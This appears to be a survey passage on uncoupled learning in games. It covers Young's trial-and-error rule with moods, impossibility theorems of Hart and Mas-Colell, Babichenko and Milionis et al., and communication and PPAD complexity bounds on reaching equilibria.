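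A content player plays his benchmark action but tries another with probability λ. If the trial pays more than his benchmark, he adopts the action and its payoff, and otherwise he ignores it. When he isn't making a trial, his payoff can change only because someone else has changed their action, and his mood then changes as follows:

| Mood | Payoff below benchmark | Payoff equal to benchmark | Payoff above benchmark |
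|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Watchful | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Watchful | Content | Content, with the higher payoff as benchmark |

Hopeful and watchful players do not experiment. A discontent player picks an action uniformly at random in every round. After each round he becomes content with some probability, which may depend on his payoff. If he does, his current action and payoff become his new benchmarks.

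In the three-by-three game, suppose both players are content at (α, α), with benchmark payoffs of 1 and 0. The column player tries β, gets 1 and keeps playing β. The row player's payoff falls to 0 for two rounds, which makes him first watchful and then discontent, and he begins to play at random. If he happens to choose β twice running, the column player's payoff falls to 0 twice and he becomes discontent too. Both now choose at random, so in each round they play (γ, γ) with probability 1/9, and there both may become content. This path needs only one trial, and all the other steps have probabilities that don't shrink with λ.

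Once the players are at (γ, γ), a single trial does no lasting harm. If the row player tries α, he still gets 1, so he goes back to γ. The column player gets 0 and becomes watchful, but his payoff recovers in the next round and he is content again. He becomes discontent only if someone makes another trial at once. Without the watchful mood, a player would start a random search whenever another player's trial hurt him.

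Young proves that in every *interdependent* game with a pure equilibrium, the share of rounds the players spend at such an equilibrium approaches 1 as λ shrinks. A game is interdependent if, whatever the players are doing, any group that leaves someone out can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. This lets discontent spread from one player to all the others. Games without payoff ties are always interdependent, and Young's proof doesn't require interdependence when there are only two players.

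With three players he does. In his counterexample, the third player's payoff is always the same, so she never changes her action once she is content. If that action makes the other two cycle, they never find the equilibrium that requires her other action.

If a game has several pure equilibria, the probability that a player becomes content again influences which of them the players reach. Talebi tested three formulas for this probability in the game between a firm that may enter a market and an incumbent who may fight, running 200 simulations of 50,000 rounds at λ = 0.01 for each. (Enter, Accommodate) accounted for 47, 72 and 12.5 percent of the time the players spent at the two pure equilibria under the three formulas.

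Young thinks the parts of the rule are plausible, though he doesn't present it as a description of how people behave. In a talk also called *Learning by trial and error*, he reported that laboratory subjects who knew nothing about the game and couldn't see the other players' actions showed the basic features of such rules.

### Moods that lead to the highest total payoff

Rules with only two moods, content and discontent, can lead the players away from equilibrium. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study an earlier rule of this kind. In an interdependent game it leads the players to the profile with the highest total payoff, whether or not that is an equilibrium. One of their examples is this Prisoner's Dilemma:

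| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A content player tries another action with a tiny probability. If his action or payoff changes, he stays content only with probability η^(1−u), where η is a small number and u is the payoff he has just received. A discontent player chooses an action at random and becomes content with probability η^(1−u). Suppose both players are discontent and η = 0.01. If they play (A, A), both become content with probability η^0.5 · η^0.5, which is 1 percent. The probability is 0.4 percent at (A, B) or (B, A) and 0.06 percent at (B, B). Since one trial is enough to unsettle any of these profiles, the players spend most of their time at (A, A), although either could gain 0.3 by switching to B alone.

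This cooperation depends on everyone following the rule. If the row player always plays A, the column player learns to play B, and the row player gets 0. If one player chooses at random in every round, the others see their payoffs keep changing and are discontent nearly all the time. Shah and Marden prove that no rule based on a player's own payoffs withstands such a player in every interdependent game.

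A selfish player can do better still by becoming content less readily at low payoffs. If the column player halves the exponent 1 − u and the row player doesn't, the rule leads to the profile that maximizes twice the row player's payoff plus the column player's. That profile is (B, A), where the row player gets 0.8 and the column player gets 0.

Bary Pradelski and Young (2012) kept all four moods from Young's method but changed the probabilities. Talebi reports that their version spends nearly all its time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

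### Why the trials cannot stop

All these players keep trying other actions, so they leave an equilibrium in a small share of rounds even after they have found it. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proves that no rule under own-payoff feedback makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. Players who stop trying other actions can no longer find out when one of them has become better.

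Babichenko's discussion paper of the same title (2010) gives a different version of the result. It requires only that the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium tend to 1, but it limits the players to finite memory. No such rule works in almost all games with a pure equilibrium either. A rule with finitely many states can use only finitely many probabilities, so a player can't let his trials fade gradually. He either makes them at some minimum rate or stops. Young's rule also has finite memory, but his theorem guarantees less, since the share stays slightly below 1 for any fixed λ.

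The answer is different for ε-equilibria, for which the discussion paper constructs a finite-memory rule. Under this rule, with probability one, the players play an ε-equilibrium in every round from some round on. Talebi explains the difference by noting that a pure equilibrium is a single point, while the ε-equilibria form a set in which players can remain while they continue to search.

Talebi also notes that no rule under own-payoff feedback can keep the players at pure equilibria even most of the time in all games that have them, which is why Young needs interdependence when there are three or more players. But if every player knows how many players there are, or has a number that identifies him, some rule converges almost surely to a pure equilibrium in all generic games that have one.

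Knowing the highest possible payoff also helps. A player who receives this maximum cannot gain by trying something else, so in the version of Pradelski and Young's rule in Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, he does not experiment. If some profile gives every player the maximum, the players of an interdependent game reach such a profile with probability one and stay there. Otherwise they keep experimenting and, if the game has a pure equilibrium, spend most of their time at the one with the highest total payoff.

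Taupin and colleagues also adapt the rule to random payoffs. Each player repeats an action for a number of rounds, averages his payoffs and rounds the average to a grid, so that small fluctuations don't change his mood. With a suitable grid and enough rounds, the players favour approximately the same profiles as they would without noise. Sample experimentation already handled noisy payoffs in weakly acyclic games in 2009, although *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) describes them as an unexplored problem for rules with benchmarks and moods.

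## What uncoupled rules cannot do and how long they take

Every rule described so far that reaches a Nash equilibrium from any starting point in general games makes the players search at random. Players who use hypothesis testing draw new models at random even though they know their own payoffs exactly, so missing payoffs don't explain the randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell gave a better explanation in the 2003 paper that introduced uncoupled rules.

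### Why smooth adjustment fails

Hart and Mas-Colell consider players who change their mixed strategies continuously. How fast a player's probabilities change depends only on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function. They prove that no smooth rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

One version of the proof uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if his coin differs from player 2's, player 2 gets 1 if his differs from player 3's, and player 3 gets 1 if his differs from player 1's. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads with probability 1/2. If player 3 instead gets 1.1 when he shows heads and player 1 shows tails, he is willing to randomise only if 1.1(1 − p) = p, where p is the probability that player 1 shows heads. Player 1's equilibrium probability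 rises to 0.524, while the other two stay at 1/2.

Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must move him in the same way in both. At (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) the rule must leave him in place, because this is the equilibrium of the changed game. It therefore also leaves him there in Jordan's original game, where he should return to 1/2. Other values of player 3's payoff give the same result for every probability near 1/2. So if one player is near but not at 1/2 and the others are at 1/2, his own rule does not move him back.

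Close to the equilibrium, a smooth rule is almost linear. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the players' distances from 1/2. Hart and Mas-Colell show that each player's speed can depend only on the distance of the player he wants to differ from, for example

d₁′ = −d₂, d₂′ = −d₃, d₃′ = −d₁.

If the three distances are equal, they shrink to zero, but any other combination spirals outwards and doubles in size about every 1.4 units of time. Changing the coefficients doesn't help. The distances in a linear system can shrink to zero from every starting point only if the effects of each distance on its own rate of change have a negative sum, and here those effects are all zero.

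An entropy bonus, which stopped the cycling in Matching Pennies, pulls each player back towards equal probabilities, wherever the equilibrium is. If the players in Jordan's game use exponential weights, the bonus stops the spiral only if its strength τ is above 1/4. A bonus that strong keeps player 1 too close to 1/2 when his equilibrium probability is different, and if the players weaken it to remove this error, the spiral returns.

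The theorem covers only rules that would converge exponentially fast once play is near the equilibrium. The result is still surprising, because an uncoupled player knows the others' strategies and his own payoffs, which is all the information he needs to be in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that reaching an equilibrium is more demanding than staying in one.

### What the successful rules give up

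Each rule that works does without at least one of the theorem's conditions:

| Rule | How it avoids the theorem |
|---|---|
| Regret testing and hypothesis testing | Players draw strategies or models at random and remember many rounds. |
| The two-recall rule of Hart and Mas-Colell | Players randomise and remember two profiles, and they look only for pure equilibria. |
| Young's trial and error | Players randomise, and their moods and benchmarks serve as memory. |
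| Regularised rules for zero-sum games | A player's own matrix also tells him his opponent's payoffs. |
| Regret matching | Players aim for a correlated equilibrium. |

The one-recall theorem showed that randomness alone is not enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that if players remember only a fixed number of rounds, however large, no uncoupled rule makes their choice probabilities converge to an equilibrium in every game. This is consistent with Germano and Lugosi's players having to lengthen their days without limit.

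Memory can also help without randomness. Suppose each of Jordan's players responds to the other player's distance from 1/2 plus the speed at which that distance is changing. The spiral then shrinks as fast as it grew. To know the speed, a player has to remember the other's strategy from a moment ago, so his behaviour no longer depends only on current strategies. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes earlier work that used this kind of anticipation to reach the mixed equilibrium of the 2003 counterexample. But no single rule of this type works in every game.

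Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, found that memory matters even more if strategies are quantum states. In their games, Bob has a dominant strategy and Alice's best reply is a kind of mirror image of it. Alice can't just reply to what she sees, as an ordinary player would, because no physical device can turn an unknown quantum state into this mirror image. Without memory, she can't reach the equilibrium even if Bob has only four possible strategies. With a few bits of memory, she can guess his strategy and test the guess, which works for any finite list of possible strategies. If his strategy can be any pure state of a single quantum bit, no finite memory is enough.

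### A game that defeats every continuous rule

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled. Their players may know everyone's payoffs and may follow any deterministic, continuous rule that leaves them in place at every Nash equilibrium. The counterexample is this game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
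| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

It has six pure equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next in one player's action, and so does the last from the first. All mixtures between neighbours are equilibria too, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

Milionis and colleagues define a rule as convergent if there is a continuous function V of the strategies that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. If a rule converged in this sense, then after enough time it would carry every starting point into a narrow tube around the loop. The set of all strategy pairs has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point inside it. The rule would carry every stage of this shrinking into the tube while leaving the loop in place,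 so one could shrink the loop to a point without leaving the tube. This is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle.

The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use randomness. For example, players who keep jumping to random strategies eventually get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although this can take exponentially long.

The definition of convergence is also strict enough to exclude some rules under which every path ends at an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, describe such a rule for this game, suggested by Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam. Play approaches a disc whose rim is the loop, then crosses the disc in one direction and stops at the rim. No function V fits this rule, because V would have to fall during the crossing and yet be equal on both sides of the rim. Tiny disturbances could also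 keep the players moving forever, by pushing them off the rim so that they cross the disc, then moving them round the rim to cross again.

The counterexample is *degenerate*, meaning that its many equilibria depend on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues show that every nondegenerate game has a convergent rule, in which the players move straight towards one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the total amount they could gain by deviating. But this rule requires someone to know the equilibrium first, and it is not uncoupled.

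They also prove a version for ε-equilibria that holds for the counterexample and all games close to it. It assumes that players stay in place at every ε-equilibrium, not only at exact equilibria. Calculations in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, suggest that the result holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### How much the players must tell each other

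Random rules avoid both theorems, but they can take a long time. Each player initially knows only his own payoffs, and the others learn about them only from his actions. A player with two actions reveals at most one bit of information per round. The number of bits that players must exchange to find an equilibrium therefore sets a minimum number of rounds for every uncoupled rule. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this connection in 2004.

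In *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, Hart and Mansour (2007) proved that in games with n players who have two actions each, finding a pure equilibrium or showing that none exists takes at least 2ⁿ bits of communication in the worst case. With 20 players, that is about a million bits, or 52,000 rounds. With 40 players, it is about 27 billion rounds, which would take 870 years at one round per second.

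The proof divides the players into two teams and gives each team a secret list of action profiles. If the players choose a profile on a team's list, everyone on that team gets 2, the highest payoff. Otherwise, two members of the team play Matching Pennies against each other, so one of them always wants to switch actions. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when some profile is on both lists. In general, two people with such lists can't find out whether the lists overlap without exchanging as many bits as there are profiles.

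For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour extend Jordan's game to n players. Player 2's payoffs depend on a secret that can take 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻² values, and player 1 must use a different probability for each value. Player 1 must therefore receive at least 2ⁿ⁻² bits, about 262,000 for 20 players. The running time of Germano and Lugosi's rule grows exponentially with the number of players, and these bounds show that this growth isn't specific to random search.

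Players can find a correlated equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits that grows only polynomially with n, so large payoff tables alone don't explain the bounds. In Hart and Mansour's method, all players run the same algorithm, which proposes a mixed strategy for each player at each step. Each player then announces only his expected payoff from the proposal.

Hart and Mansour's bound for mixed equilibria relies on exact probabilities that take many digits to write down, so it doesn't settle whether approximate equilibria are easier to reach. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that they are still hard to reach if ε is a small enough constant. With n players, the number of rounds grows exponentially in n, even if a small share of the players may play anything. With two players who have N actions each, it grows at least as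 fast as some power of N.

Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy compared with finding one, since each player can use his own payoffs to report whether he wants to deviate. The proof therefore needs a game whose equilibria are hard to find even though they are easy to check. It starts from a huge network in which every point has at most one link in and one link out. The players know where one path starts and have to find an end of a path, but each of them holds only part of the information about every link. Babichenko and Rubinstein convert the path into a continuous function f that leaves a point almost unchanged only near an end. In the resulting game, roughly, one player tries to match the other's point, and the other tries to choose the value of f at the first player's point. In any approximate equilibrium the two points nearly agree, so the players have found an end.

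Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the bound for two players almost to N². Two players can always do it in about N² bits if one of them announces his whole matrix, so in the worst case they can hardly do better than that. Yet an approximate equilibrium needs only on the order of log N actions per player and is short enough to describe in about log² N bits. The paper compares the three kinds of equilibrium for two players and a small constant ε:

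| Approximate equilibrium | Bits the players must exchange |
|---|---|
| Nash | at least N^(2−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows |
| Correlated | at most about N log N |
| Coarse correlated | at most a power of log N |

Players can reach a less accurate equilibrium with much less communication. When payoffs are between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.382, a number of bits polynomial in log N is enough for a Nash equilibrium too.

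Approximate correlated equilibria are no shorter to describe than approximate Nash equilibria. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) shows that in some games an approximate correlated equilibrium needs on the order of log² N/ε⁴ action pairs, as many as an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player uses log N/ε² actions. So the difference between the two lies in how hard they are to find.

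Correlated equilibria can also be slow to reach in games where players move in turn. Peng and Rubinstein (2024) prove in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, the number of rounds needed in these games must grow faster than any power of the logarithm of the game's size.

In a zero-sum game, each player can compute his strategy alone, and players who instead adjust to expected payoffs also converge quickly. If each player has N actions and uses exponential weights with extra weight on the latest round, the duality gap falls to order (log N)/T after T rounds. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves a lower bound that matches this rate up to a constant, improving on the earlier bound of order 1/T by Daskalakis and colleagues.

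### Computing an equilibrium from known matrices

The communication bounds let each player calculate as much as he likes for free. Calculation has a cost of its own, which remains even if one person knows every matrix. In a zero-sum game it is small. The row player chooses his probabilities x(i) and a number v, and solves the linear program

maximise v subject to Σ x(i)·u(i, j) ≥ v for every column j.

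In other two-player games, the hard part is finding which actions each player uses in equilibrium. Once those are known, the probabilities can be found by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, but two players with 20 actions each have about 10¹² possible combinations of actions in use. Methods faster than checking them all exist for many games, but nobody has found one that is fast for every game.

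Finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even for two players. PPAD is the class of search problems that a computer can quickly translate into the path puzzle above, with a short program that lists each point's links. An end always exists, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

Accepting a small error ε helps only partly. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) reviews the results for two players with N actions each. If ε must shrink like a power of 1/N, the problem is still PPAD-complete. If ε is a small constant, the known method takes about N^(log N) steps, and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that no method is much faster if PPAD problems are as hard as theorists believe. For 1,000 actions, that is about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

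*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the best guarantee for a fast algorithm, an ε of about 0.3095. A player may therefore still give up almost a third of the payoff range.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game is no longer easy when teams compete. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete for games of two against two, even if every player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

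These results also limit learning, because if players could quickly calculate each step of a rule and always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, a computer could solve the problem by simulating them. The limit applies to coupled rules too, but unlike the communication bounds, it depends on the unproven belief that PPAD problems are hard. It also doesn't rule out a rule with easy steps that takes exponentially many rounds.

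Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no continuous, deterministic rule whose steps are easy to compute converges in every nondegenerate game, unless PPAD problems are easy to solve. They prove this for rules that head straight for one equilibrium. A single step of such a rule gives a line that contains an equilibrium, which can then be found quickly. Computing the step must therefore be as hard as finding the equilibrium.

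The usual kind of proof doesn't work for rules in general, because a rule's next step could always be a tiny move under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Anyone can calculate that move, so querying the rule for its next step reveals nothing about where the equilibrium is.

### Three separate costs

A player who doesn't know his payoffs needs samples to learn them, and he gets these by exploring. The players still have to communicate, and exploration doesn't help with that. A player draws his random trials without regard to his payoffs, so the others can learn what he wants only from his intended actions. Exploration also doesn't make an equilibrium easier to compute, since the computation is hard even when the matrices are known exactly.

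In a zero-sum game, only sampling takes a long time. In a general game whose players know their own payoffs, the players don't need to sample, but communication and computation still take a long time. Even if the players reveal their matrices to each other, they still have to compute an equilibrium.

When players see only their own payoffs, each step of the search requires many rounds of sampling, which multiplies the total time. In the earlier example of regret testing in Matching Pennies, players who knew their regrets exactly could replace each day of 100,000 rounds with a single step, but the search would still take about 230 steps.

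Small-probability trials therefore save the most when players check whether their strategies form an equilibrium, since each player needs only one average payoff per action. Finding strategies that pass this check for every player may still take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players.
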